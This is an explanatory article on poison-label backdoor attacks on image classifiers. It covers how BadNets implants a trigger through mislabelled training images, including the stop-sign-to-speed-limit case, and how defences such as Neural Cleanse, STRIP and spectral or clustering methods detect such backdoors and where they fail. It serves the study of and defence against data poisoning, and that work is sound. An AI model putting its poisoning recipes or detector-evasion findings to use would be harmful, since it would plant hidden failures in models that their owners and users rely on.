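# Trigger design and implanting in poison-label backdoor attacks: how variants tried to improve on BadNets

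## What is a poison-label backdoor attack, and how did BadNets carry one out?

In a backdoor attack, the attacker interferes with the training of a machine-learning model. The trained model works normally on ordinary inputs, but gives an answer of the attacker's choosing whenever an input carries a certain mark, called the *trigger*. In a poison-label backdoor attack, the attacker puts the trigger on some of the training examples and gives those examples a wrong label. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) carried out the first such attack on deep neural networks. Most later attacks use the BadNets method with one part changed.

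Most of this research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list ("cat", "truck", "stop sign"). Nearly all of these classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for each label by passing the picture through layers of arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, are learned from a *training set* of labelled pictures. A program runs the pictures through the network, uses a *loss function* to measure how far the scores are from the labels, adjusts the weights to reduce that distance, and repeats this many times. The owner then tries the network on a separate set of pictures, the test set. Nothing in this procedure checks that the training labels are correct, so if a picture of a frog is labelled "truck", the program adjusts the weights to raise the picture's "truck" score.

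The *target label* is the label that the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. A *poisoned sample* is a training example that the attacker has altered or added, and the *poisoning rate* is the share of poisoned samples in the training set. The usual test dataset is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. *BackdoorBench*, a software benchmark for attacks and defences, lists 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10 (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). A poisoning rate of 5% on CIFAR-10 means 2,500 poisoned images, and 0.3% means 150.

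Two numbers describe how well an attack works. *Benign accuracy* (BA) is the share of untouched test images that the backdoored model labels correctly. It has to stay close to the accuracy of an honestly trained model, or the owner will suspect something. *Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. Testers usually leave out images that already belong to that class. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, stamped the trigger only on test images of other classes. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so 9,000 remain, and if the model gives the target label to 8,910 of them, the ASR is 99%. Counting all 10,000 would inflate the ASR, because even a model with no backdoor would correctly give the target label to most of the 1,000 images in the target class and score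 about 10%.

Backdoor attacks differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed very slightly so that an honestly trained model gets them wrong. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), distinguishes the two by what the attacker needs. Someone making an adversarial example doesn't interfere with training, but typically has to query the finished model many times to find the right change. A backdoor attacker needs access to some part of the training, but no computation after that, because the trigger is known in advance. Ordinary data poisoning differs from both in that it aims to make the model worse in general, so measuring the model's accuracy reveals the attack.

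### Why the wrong label helps

In the frog example, the attacker stamps a small white square on the picture and labels it "truck". Only the square predicts that label. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, attribute the strength of poison-label attacks to this mismatch. Because the content of each poisoned image contradicts its label, the model can fit the label only by using the trigger, which is simple and easy to learn.

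In a *clean-label* attack, the poisoned samples keep their correct labels. The attacker puts the square on pictures of trucks and leaves the label as "truck". The network can already predict that label from the wheels and the cargo bed, so it may learn little about the square. Attackers therefore usually have to do something extra, such as distorting the trucks to make them hard to recognise. Li and colleagues report that clean-label attacks usually succeed less often than poison-label ones.

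In exchange, clean-label attackers get poisoned data that is harder to spot. *Checkerboard* (2026), a paper on clean-label triggers, points out that a person who looks through the training set and finds a frog labelled "truck" has reason to be suspicious. Shrinking the square until nobody can see it does not hide the wrong label. Goldblum and colleagues add the more practical objection that a poison-label attacker must have some influence over the labelling. Someone who only posts pictures online for others to collect and label does not have that influence.

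Poisoning rates for the two kinds of attack can also be hard to compare. In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025), for instance, the BadNets attacker alters 10% of the images in every class, while the clean-label attacker alters 10% of the images in the target class only. On CIFAR-10, a 10% rate would therefore mean 5,000 altered images for the first attacker and 500 for the second.

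### What the attacker can reach

A *data-only* attacker can change only the training data. A *training-control* attacker can also set the loss function or run the training. Li and colleagues tie these positions to everyday situations. If a user downloads a dataset from a stranger and trains on it, the stranger is a data-only attacker, and the user can still inspect the data, clean it, and change how the training runs. If the user sends data to a cloud company for training, the company can secretly alter the data and the training schedule, and the user sees only the result. The company cannot alter the network's structure, because the user specified it and would notice. If the user downloads a finished model, the attacker has controlled everything up to the download. An attack that needs only the data works in all of these situations, so data-only attacks count as the more serious threat even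 when their success rates are lower.

*BackdoorBox* (Li, Ya and colleagues, 2023), a software toolbox, also includes attackers who tamper with a model after training, for example by flipping bits of the stored weights. Most of these attacks involve no poisoned data.

Researchers sometimes classify the same attack differently. BackdoorBox lists WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warp of the whole picture, as a data-only attack, while BackdoorBench lists it as a training-control attack. The distinction matters when comparing success rates, because an ASR of 99% means something different if the attacker only supplied some pictures than if the attacker ran the whole training.

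### Three risks in one sum

Li and colleagues put the poisoning attacks into a single formula. It needs three quantities, each of them a probability of something going wrong for somebody:

- The *standard risk* is the probability that the model mislabels a clean image.
- The *backdoor risk* is the probability that the model fails to give a triggered image the label that the attacker wants for it.
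- The *perceivable risk* is the probability that a person or a program recognises a triggered image as malicious.

The attacker would like all of them to be small. Li and colleagues write the attack as a search for the trigger and the network weights that minimise

standard risk + λ₁ × backdoor risk + λ₂ × perceivable risk,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are numbers, zero or larger, that say how much the attacker cares about each term. The standard risk runs over the part of the training set that the attacker leaves alone, and the other two run over the part that the attacker poisons. Benign accuracy and ASR are the same quantities seen from the other side. On test images, BA is one minus the standard risk and ASR is one minus the backdoor risk.

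The attacker's desired label may depend on the true label, so the formula includes a rule that maps true labels to desired ones. In an *all-to-one* attack, the rule maps every class to the same target label. In an *all-to-all* attack, it maps each class to a different label, typically that of the next class on the list.

BadNets is a special case with three settings. The attacker picks one trigger beforehand, so there is no search over triggers. λ₂ is zero: the attacker attaches no cost to being seen. And λ₁ equals m/(N − m), where N is the number of training images and m the number of poisoned ones. That fraction looks odd, but a line of arithmetic explains it. The standard risk is the number of mistakes on clean images divided by N − m. The backdoor risk is the number of mistakes on poisoned images divided by m, and multiplying it by m/(N − m) leaves those mistakes divided by N − m as well.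 So the whole sum is the total count of mistakes on the poisoned training set, with each image weighing the same, over a constant. Minimising that is what ordinary training does already. (Real training replaces the count of mistakes with a smooth loss function, since a count gives the program no slope to follow.)

The victim's own training program will therefore implant the backdoor with no change to the loss, and a data-only attacker who keeps to this recipe can raise the backdoor's weight, λ₁, only by poisoning more images. On CIFAR-10, λ₁ is 2,500/47,500, or about 0.053, at a poisoning rate of 5%, and about 0.003 at a rate of 0.3%. A training-control attacker can set λ₁ to any value.

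The formula also describes attacks that must keep their changes to an image's pixels within some bound, if λ₂ is infinite and an image counts as recognisable once it differs from the original by more than that bound. But the formula is more a way to classify attacks than a tool for making them, because nobody has a dependable way to compute the perceivable risk, which depends on who is inspecting the images and what tools they use.

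### The BadNets recipe

When BadNets was written, training a large network took weeks on many processors, so people outsourced the training or downloaded a trained network and adapted it. In the paper's scenario, a user sends a trainer the training data and a description of the network (how many layers, how large) and gets back the weights. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so they test the network on held-out images the trainer has never seen and accept it only if its accuracy reaches an agreed level. A malicious trainer has to pass this test and still make the network misbehave on triggered inputs.

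With a free hand the trainer could build a second small network next to the first, let it watch for the trigger, and add a final layer that overrides the normal answer when the trigger appears. The user would notice the extra parts. What Gu and colleagues wanted to find out was whether the network that the user ordered could do both jobs with nothing changed except its weights. They found such weights by poisoning the training set:

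1. Choose at random a share p of the training images.
2. Make a copy of each and put the trigger on the copy.
3. Give the copy the label that the attacker wants.
4. Add the copies to the training set, leaving the originals in place.
5. Train the network on the enlarged set.

Because the original images stay in the training set, the network is trained on two versions of each chosen image, one unmodified with its true label and one with the trigger and a false label. The two images differ only in the trigger, so the network learns to associate the trigger with the false label.

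Later researchers mostly replace the original images instead of adding poisoned copies. *Diversity Matters* (2026), a paper on choosing which images to poison, formally describes the attack as replacing the selected training images with their triggered, relabelled versions. This slightly changes the poisoning rate. Replacing 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images gives a rate of 5%, whereas adding 2,500 copies gives a set of 52,500 and a rate of about 4.8%.

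More importantly, the BadNets attacker also controlled the training. Gu and colleagues allow "arbitrary modifications to the training procedure", which include poisoning the data, changing the learning rate and batch size, and setting weights by hand. In some of their runs on handwritten digits, the training error did not settle until they changed the learning rate and batch size. Strictly speaking, the original BadNets was therefore a training-control attack, and *Demon in the Variant* (2019), a paper on detecting poisoned data, describes it as giving the attacker full control of the training. Goldblum and colleagues credit Xinyun Chen and others, who published in the same year as BadNets, with showing that the method works without any access to training.

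Researchers have since settled on the weaker version of BadNets, in which the attacker only poisons the data. BackdoorBench and BackdoorBox both list it as data-only, and a 2025 survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, treats it as the standard case of dataset poisoning. Present-day versions look much like the one in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, which put a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom-right corner of randomly chosen images and changed their labels to class 0, at rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. The convention seems fair, since poisoned data turned out to be enough. But it means that "BadNets" in a recent table of results is a re-creation, with a different trigger, network and attacker from the 2017 original.

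### Handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network was a standard one, with two convolutional layers (which slide small filters across the image and record where each filter matches) followed by two fully connected layers. When trained on unpoisoned data, it classified 99.5% of images correctly.

Gu and colleagues tried two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom-right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels there. They first checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so none of those images would set off the backdoor by accident. The dark corner also made the backdoor about as easy to learn as it could be, since a bright pixel there always meant the trigger was present.

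The single-target attack gave triggered images of one digit the label of another. The experimenters ran it with the single-pixel trigger on all 90 ordered pairs of digits. The least successful attack, which relabeled 1 as 5, failed to produce the attacker's label on 0.09% of triggered images, an ASR of 99.91%. The longer 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, reports error rates on clean images of 0.45% to 0.67% for the backdoored networks and 0.5% for the network without a backdoor. A user who tested accuracy on clean images would have accepted all the backdoored networks. Each attack applied to images of only one digit, so it was narrower than the all-to-one attack that later became standard, in which the trigger has to produce the same label on images of any class.

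In the all-to-all attack, the network should classify a triggered 0 as 1, a triggered 1 as 2, and so on. It therefore has to recognise the digit as well as the trigger, since it can't give the same answer for every triggered image. The average error on triggered images was 0.56%, ranging from 0.18% for images of 1 to 0.99% for images of 9. The 9s were also the hardest digit for the honest network, which got 1.19% of them wrong. The average error on clean images was very slightly lower than the honest network's, but the difference was too small to be meaningful.

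The experimenters also varied the poisoned share of the training set, trying 10%, 33% and 50%. Adding poisoned copies of half the images gives 33%, and adding copies of all of them gives 50%. As the share rose, the model made fewer errors on triggered images and more on clean ones. The attack still worked at 10%, the lowest share they tried, which they considered small. Much smaller shares can also work. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured an ASR of 100% for BadNets on CIFAR-10 with 0.3% of the images poisoned, and no loss of benign accuracy.

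### Road signs

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that MNIST is a toy problem, so they moved to a more realistic task, recognizing American traffic signs in 8,612 photographs taken from a car. They used Faster R-CNN, a network that first finds the regions of a picture that may hold an object and then classifies each region. Their network distinguished stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs.

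BadNets tried a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers, each about as large as a Post-it note on the sign. The dataset records where the sign is in each photograph, so BadNets could scale the trigger to fit and paste it onto the lower part of the sign. The dataset does not record the sign's angle, so BadNets could not tilt the trigger to match. Poisoned stop signs received the label "speed limit".

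| Network | Clean signs, average accuracy (%) | Clean speed-limit signs, accuracy (%) | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

The backdoored networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. That is well below the near-perfect rates on digits, though on a harder problem where the trigger varies in size and position. Gu and colleagues describe average accuracy on clean signs as comparable to that of the honest network, which is true or nearly so. But all three backdoored networks lost accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class, and the one with the bomb trigger lost 12 points. Even in this first demonstration, a user who checked each class separately would have had reason to ask questions.

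A second version of the attack gave each triggered sign a random wrong label, to cause errors in general rather than one particular mistake. With the yellow square as the trigger, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 1.3%. An honestly trained network scored 82.0% on the same triggered signs and 90.0% on clean ones, so the sticker itself lowers accuracy somewhat, but the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the fall.

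BadNets also tested a physical trigger by photographing a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck to it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The photograph became one of the best-known images in the field, but one picture of one sign is little evidence of how often a physical trigger would work from other distances and angles.

The last experiment tested whether a backdoor survives *transfer learning*, in which a user takes a network trained for one task and retrains part of it for another. In its scenario, a user downloads the backdoored American network and adapts it to Swedish signs, which fall into five classes instead of three. The user keeps the convolutional layers unchanged and trains the fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images only. The resulting network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of those with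 the trigger. A Swedish network adapted from an American network without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger therefore lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points in the first network and 2.5 in the second.

These figures are accuracies, and subtracting them from one does not give an attack success rate (ASR), because the attacker cannot choose a Swedish target label in advance. After retraining, the trigger only makes the network more likely to misclassify a sign. For some classes, the sticker lowered the clean network's accuracy by a similar amount. On Swedish warning signs, the clean network fell from 68.1% to 50.8%, and the backdoored network fell from 63.5% to 40.9%. The backdoor's survival also depends on the victim keeping the convolutional layers frozen. Goldblum and colleagues note that this basic kind of backdoor almost disappears when a user retrains the whole network.

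The abstract of the 2017 paper gives a larger average drop in accuracy for the transfer attack, 25%. That figure is for a strengthened version in which the attacker edits the weights of the American network by hand before publishing it. The 13-point drop above came from poisoning alone.

In the journal version, Gu and colleagues examined whether a backdoored network could reach a victim through the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular place to download trained networks. Each model was supposed to be published with a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that lets users check that nobody has swapped it. Of 27 model pages, 20 listed no hash. One popular model had a hash that did not match its file, and none of the 25 comments under it mentioned this. Keras, another widely used library, had a bug that skipped the check, so it still loaded a model after they replaced the model's hash with zeros.

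### Filters and neurons that respond to the trigger

The attacker changed only the network's weights, so Gu and colleagues looked for the backdoor there. For the digit networks, they plotted the first convolutional layer's 16 filters, each 5 by 5 pixels, which were few enough to inspect by eye. Both the single-pixel network and the pattern network had filters that appeared to detect only the trigger.

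The traffic-sign networks had no such filters in their first layer. Gu and colleagues suggest this is because the trigger appears at many sizes and angles in the traffic-sign images, so the network may build its detector gradually over several layers, as networks do for ordinary objects. They therefore examined the last convolutional layer, whose 256 channels feed the final classification. They averaged each unit's activity over clean images and over triggered images, then took the difference. Three groups of units were active only when the trigger was present, while the rest of the layer behaved the same either way. The same groups responded to the trigger in the Swedish network, as expected, since the victim had not changed that layer.

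A difference between two averages shows that the units respond to the trigger, but not that they cause the wrong answers. The strengthened attack provides stronger evidence that they do. Gu and colleagues made these units respond more strongly by multiplying their incoming weights and biases by a factor k, then repeated the Swedish retraining. Accuracy on triggered signs fell from 61.6% to 45.1% at k = 20 and to 30.8% at k = 100, so these units cause at least a good part of the backdoor's effect.

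Accuracy on clean signs fell too, from 74.9% to 68.3% at k = 20 and 59.4% at k = 100. This conflicts with the claim by Gu and colleagues that the units are active if and only if the trigger is present. A unit of this type outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, and multiplying its weights and bias by a positive number doesn't change an output of zero. If the units had output zero on every clean sign, the scaling would not have changed clean accuracy, so some of them must respond, at least weakly, to clean signs.

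Still, a few units that react much more to a sticker than to anything else are conspicuous inside a network. Tajalli and colleagues call such a measurable trace a *footprint*, and look for footprints in the input image, in the internal features the network computes from it, and in the network's parameters. BadNets left footprints in all three places, and the first defenders soon found them.

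## What gave BadNets away?

BadNets left several signs that a defender could find. The patch is visible in the image, and the poisoned training images have labels that do not match their content. Every triggered image carries the same pattern, which has the same effect on all of them. Inside the network, the poisoned images form a separate cluster among the images that share their label. Defenders built checks on each of these weaknesses, and later attackers mostly tried to evade at least one of these checks.

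The simplest check is to look at the image. A white square in the corner of a photograph is easy to see, and a program can search for the high frequencies that its sharp edges add. But Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *STRIP* that classifiers usually run without a person watching, so the attacker often has no need to hide the trigger. They and other defenders looked instead at how the patch affects the network.

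### A small patch that works on every image

To make an honest network call every picture a truck, someone would have to repaint a good part of each picture. In a network with a BadNets backdoor, one small square is enough. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, used this difference to find backdoors in finished models. The defender needs the model and some correctly labelled images, but not the training data or any example of the trigger. The method has these steps:

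1. Pick a label t and treat it as a possible target label.
2. Search for a pattern Δ and a mask m that together send clean images of all other classes to t. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pixel x becomes (1 − m)x + mΔ. At m = 1 the pattern replaces the pixel, and at m = 0 the pixel stays as it was.
3. Keep the mask small by minimising loss + λ|m|. The loss measures how far the network is from answering t, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels covered. The program adjusts λ as it goes, so that more than 99% of the images still reach t.
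4. Repeat this for every label, which gives one mask per label.
5. Flag any label whose mask is unusually small.

Finally, the defender computes the median mask size and the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a mask's size from that median, then multiplies the deviation by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. A label's *anomaly index* is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by the scaled deviation. An index above 2 counts as suspicious. Suppose the median mask covers 64 pixels, the scaled deviation is 13, and one label needs only 16 pixels. Its index is (64 − 16)/13, or about 3.7, so the defender flags it.

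Wang and colleagues trained four networks with BadNets backdoors: one for handwritten digits, one for German traffic signs and two for faces. The trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image, and poisoned images made up 10% to 20% of the training data. Every backdoored network had an anomaly index above 3, and every clean one stayed below 2. The method flagged only the true target label in three of the four backdoored networks. In the fourth, which distinguished 1,283 faces, it also flagged 23 labels that were not targets.

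The search also recovers a patch close to the trigger, in the same corner of the image but often a little smaller. To repair the networks, Wang and colleagues put this patch on a fifth of a small training sample, kept the correct labels, and retrained each network for a single pass. The attack success rate fell from over 97% to below 7%. The same retraining without the patch left it above 93%, so the patch accounted for nearly all of the drop.

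Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on images of any class, and that only a few labels have backdoors. On 32 by 32 pixel images of traffic signs, it failed to detect square triggers larger than 14 by 14 pixels, because the mask for the target label was then about as large as the masks for other labels. It was also less reliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels had backdoors, since the outlier test compares each label with the rest. If a trigger works only on images of one class, the defender has to search every pair of source and target labels, which multiplies the computation by the number of labels.

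A defender can also wait for a triggered image to arrive. STRIP checks each image as it reaches the classifier:

1. Make N copies of the image and blend each copy with a different clean image.
2. Run the blends through the network and record the probability yᵢ that it gives to each label i.
3. Calculate the entropy of each blend's probabilities, −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ, and average it over the N blends. Entropy is zero when the network is certain of one label, and highest when it considers all labels equally likely.
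4. Reject the image if the average falls below a threshold.

The defender sets the threshold using only clean images, for instance at the level that would reject 1% of them. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the target label is 7. When they blended a clean 8 separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the network's predictions varied. When they put the square on the same 8 and repeated the blends, the network predicted 7 every time.

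The formula measures how uncertain the network's prediction is for each blend, not whether the blends receive the same label. The score would also be zero if the network predicted a different label for each blend with complete certainty. In practice, low uncertainty and matching labels occur together, because overlaying one picture on another makes the prediction uncertain unless a trigger determines the label.

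With N = 100 and a threshold that rejected 1% of clean images, STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits with a white square in the corner. In tests with other patches on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, it missed no triggered images. For one CIFAR-10 trigger, the lowest entropy among 2,000 clean images was 0.029, while the highest among 2,000 triggered images was less than a hundred-millionth. STRIP can also detect large triggers, as it did with a cartoon picture spread faintly over the whole image.

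STRIP works only if the trigger survives blending and determines the prediction regardless of what else is in the picture. Gao and colleagues also built a CIFAR-10 backdoor that worked on images from seven chosen classes but seldom on images from the two others they tested. They concede that STRIP appears ineffective against this kind of trigger unless the defender already has some triggered images to compare.

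### Two groups under one label

Neural Cleanse and STRIP work without the training data. A defender who has the data can look for the poisoned images themselves. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, begin with the observation that a real 0 and a triggered 9 labelled "0" get the same answer for different reasons. In the first case the network responds to the shape of a 0, and in the second to the shape of a 9 together with the trigger. This difference should show in the network's *activations*, the numbers that its units output. Activation Clustering looks for it as follows:

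1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run the training images through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the label scores.
3. Sort the images by label, and compress each image's activations to ten numbers.
4. Split the images under each label into two groups with *k-means*, a procedure that places two centres and assigns every image to the nearer one.
5. Decide whether either group is poisoned.

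The last step is necessary because k-means returns two groups even when there is no poison. The most reliable test was to train a new network without one of the groups and then use it to classify that group. The new network mostly gives clean images the label they already have, but it mostly gives poisoned images the label of the class they came from, because it never learned the trigger. Comparing the sizes of the groups takes less computation. When 15% of a digit class was poisoned, it split 85 to 15, while clean digit classes split between 50 to 50 and 70 to 30.

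On MNIST with a BadNets-style trigger and 10% poison, the method grouped 99.97% of images correctly. Clustering the raw pixels grouped only 58.6% correctly, so the separation comes mostly from what the network has learned. On American traffic signs with a picture of a Post-it note as the trigger, the method made no mistakes.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a naturally varied class would split into its own subgroups rather than into clean and poisoned images. They merged the 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, and the method still sorted 99.9% of images correctly. Their explanation is that the network had to tell 7s and 8s from 4s, but not from each other. The method therefore assumes that poisoned images keep the features of their original class, and that they are a minority under the target label.

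Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use the same kind of internal features but give every image a score:

1. Train a network and take the feature vector R(x) of each image x from one of the later layers.
2. For each label, subtract the average vector R̄.
3. Find the direction v along which the remaining vectors vary most (the top singular vector).
4. Give each image the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
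5. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have poisoned by the defender's estimate, and retrain from scratch.

The direction v tends to point towards the poison because poisoning adds variance in that direction. Suppose a share ε of the images under a label are poisoned, and the average clean vector and the average poisoned vector lie a distance d apart. This adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between the averages. If d is large, the images vary more along this line than along any other. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups when d² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. The distance required for this guarantee grows as the attacker poisons fewer images, from about 11σ when 5% of the class is poisoned to about 24σ when 1% is.

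Tran and colleagues tested patches shaped like an X, an L or a single pixel on CIFAR-10, with 250 or 500 poisoned images for a class of 5,000. The attacks succeeded on 74% to 99.9% of triggered images. One round of removal left between 0 and 57 poisoned images, with the 57 coming from the weakest of these attacks. Retraining then brought the success rate to within one percentage point of a clean network's. Here too, the method failed on raw pixels. Tran and colleagues assume that the changed label forces the network to amplify the trigger, which makes the poisoned images stand out. That seems less certain for very subtle triggers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the single pixel on CIFAR-10 as a case where clean and poisoned features do not separate well.

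### Why the network learns the patch so early

The poisoned images also stand out during training. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and tracked the average loss on clean and poisoned images separately. The loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in all nine cases. For six of the attacks, including BadNets, it was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training set).

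A fixed patch is easy to learn because it has the same pixels in the same place and always comes with the same label, so every poisoned image pushes the weights in much the same direction. Trucks, by contrast, differ in colour, angle and background, and some are hard to recognise, so the network needs many epochs to learn them all.

Li, Koren and colleagues argue that this is a dilemma for any attacker, because a trigger that works with few poisoned images has to be easy to learn, and that exposes it early in training. They report that models generally learned stronger attacks faster, though two of the three slower attacks still succeeded on over 99% of triggered images.

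Deleting the images with the lowest loss after a few epochs doesn't work well, because some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point, while many clean ones reach a low loss soon afterwards. A few dozen poisoned images that escape deletion can be enough to implant some backdoors. The defence therefore has two stages. For the first 20 epochs, whenever the loss on an image drops below 0.5, the training program raises it again. Clean images stay around that level, but the network learns poisoned ones so quickly that their loss still falls below it. The program then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. For the remaining 80 epochs, it trains normally on the rest but raises the loss on the images it set aside, so that the network unlearns the link between trigger and label.

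This cut the attack success rate of BadNets on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 3.04%, with no loss of benign accuracy. The rate was still only 4.98% when half the training set was poisoned. The defence was weaker against Blend, an attack that mixes a faint second picture into the whole image. With Blend, 16.23% of triggered images still received the target label. Li, Koren and colleagues suspect that such triggers resemble natural patterns in clean pictures. In the same experiments, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures detected BadNets well but did poorly on four attacks with whole-image or more complex triggers.

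### How well the detectors hold up

Most of these figures come from tests that each method's inventors ran on small images and against simple patches. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found such tests typical. About 73% of the papers used only MNIST or CIFAR-10, and BadNets and Blend were the most common test attacks. Only about 58% covered an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it.

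They also ran more than 3,000 experiments, covering larger datasets and several kinds of network. With Spectral Signatures as the defense, attacks on CIFAR-100 still succeeded 41.4% of the time on average when 0.5% of the data was poisoned, and 95.3% when 20% was. Anti-Backdoor Learning severely reduced accuracy on clean images from ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Neural Cleanse detected BadNets but not *Narcissus* (2022), a clean-label attack.

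Part of the CIFAR-100 result may be due to the small size of its classes, which have only 500 training images each. If an attacker poisons 1% of the whole set and gives those 500 images one target label, they make up half the images under that label. At 20% there are 10,000 of them, and the clean images become the outliers. Spectral Signatures was designed for cases where the poisoned images are a minority, which they aren't at these rates.

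Abad and colleagues also ran every defence with its default settings, which they say probably understates how well several of them work. Even so, a defence that needs new settings for every dataset is hard to rely on, because the defender doesn't know what attack to tune it for. The original figures are good evidence that BadNets is easy to detect on small datasets, but much weaker evidence that a detector will catch other attacks.

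### The wrong label

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures work on BadNets largely because of the wrong label, which puts images of one class among images of another. A person can also find the wrong labels by looking at enough images. When 5% of the training set is poisoned, a random sample of 100 images contains at least one poisoned image 99.4% of the time. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the chance is only 26%, and the inspector has to look at about 1,000 images for a 95% chance of seeing one. An inspector who finds only one mislabelled image may also assume it is an honest mistake.

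A detector makes the inspection much shorter. Chen and colleagues shrank the images in each suspicious group and arranged them in a mosaic. One mosaic from the "speed limit" class clearly showed stop signs with Post-it notes on them. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner and colleagues, 2019) argues that poisoned images are outliers, so even if an attack gets past one filter, a better one will probably flag them for a person to inspect. The filter doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it puts enough poisoned images among the first ones the person checks.

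Programs can also check labels directly. Abbasi and colleagues list several methods, including nearest-neighbour tests, which compare an image's label with those of the most similar images, and confident learning, which uses a model's predictions to find labels that are probably wrong. But a network trained on the poisoned data has learned to label a triggered frog "truck", so its prediction will match the wrong label. Chen and colleagues therefore left the suspicious group out before they retrained.

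Clean-label attacks remove the mismatch between image and label, but the attacker then has to find another way to make the network learn the trigger. Turner and colleagues did this by making the poisoned images harder to classify, using either small adversarial changes to the pixels or a generative model, while keeping each image recognisable to a person.

Poisoned images with correct labels can evade automated detectors as well as people. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested Spectral Signatures on a class of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned but correctly labelled. The test ran the detector on that class alone and let it flag 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it flagged none of the poisoned ones. Their features were close to those of the clean images, so the averages of the two groups were not far enough apart for the method to detect.

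*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) points out that clean-label attacks have lower success rates despite higher poisoning rates. Early clean-label attacks also relied on knowing the entire training set, but the attacker in *Narcissus* needs only examples of the target class and poisons just 0.05% of the training set.

*Checkerboard*, from May 2026, narrowed the gap further. Its trigger makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker in a chessboard pattern. Neighbouring pixels in natural photographs tend to be similar, so under a simple model of that smoothness, the pattern that stands out most is the one in which every pixel differs as much as possible from its neighbours. On CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 10 brightness levels out of 255, poisoning 20 images gave a success rate of 95.72%, and poisoning a single image gave 74.41%. Under the same limits, Turner and colleagues' attack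 and Narcissus both stayed below 1%.

Even this attack has drawbacks that a poison-label attacker avoids. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, Checkerboard needed 520 poisoned images to reach a success rate of 83.76%. Those images made up only 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class. With 460 images, the success rate fell to 59.23%. The attack was also much weaker on transformers (a newer type of network) trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. With 20 poisoned images, one transformer gave the target label to only 35.77% of triggered images.

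A poison-label attacker can take images from any class, while a clean-label attacker can poison no more images than the target class contains, which is 1% of the training set on CIFAR-100.

The wrong label also matters only if somebody can check it. As Tran and colleagues note, modern networks need so much data that their owners often can't vet it properly. If the attacker trains the network and delivers only the finished model, the user never sees the labels. Gao and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that such an attacker would hand over the poisoned images. Many researchers therefore kept the wrong label and tried to make the trigger harder to find.

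## Can a fixed pattern be made too faint to notice?

The most direct way to hide a BadNets trigger is to make it fainter. Chen, Liu and colleagues tried this in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), published the same year as BadNets. They assume an attacker who knows neither the network nor the training data, can add only a few images to the training set, and wants those images to look normal to anyone who checks them.

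### Blending in a second picture

Instead of pasting a patch over part of the image, Chen, Liu and colleagues mixed a second picture into the whole of it:

new image = α × pattern + (1 − α) × original image

The *blend ratio* α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the pattern when it is mixed into the image. Suppose a pixel has brightness 200 in the image and 50 in the pattern. With α = 0.2, the new brightness is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 200 = 170. The brightness changes by α times the difference between the two values, here 30 levels. Because brightness runs from 0 to 255, no pixel can change by more than 51 levels at α = 0.2, or by more than about 5 at α = 0.02.

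Later papers call this attack Blend. It differs from BadNets only in its pattern. Li, Jiang and colleagues give both attacks the same settings in the formula that covers all poisoning attacks, so the victim's ordinary training implants both.

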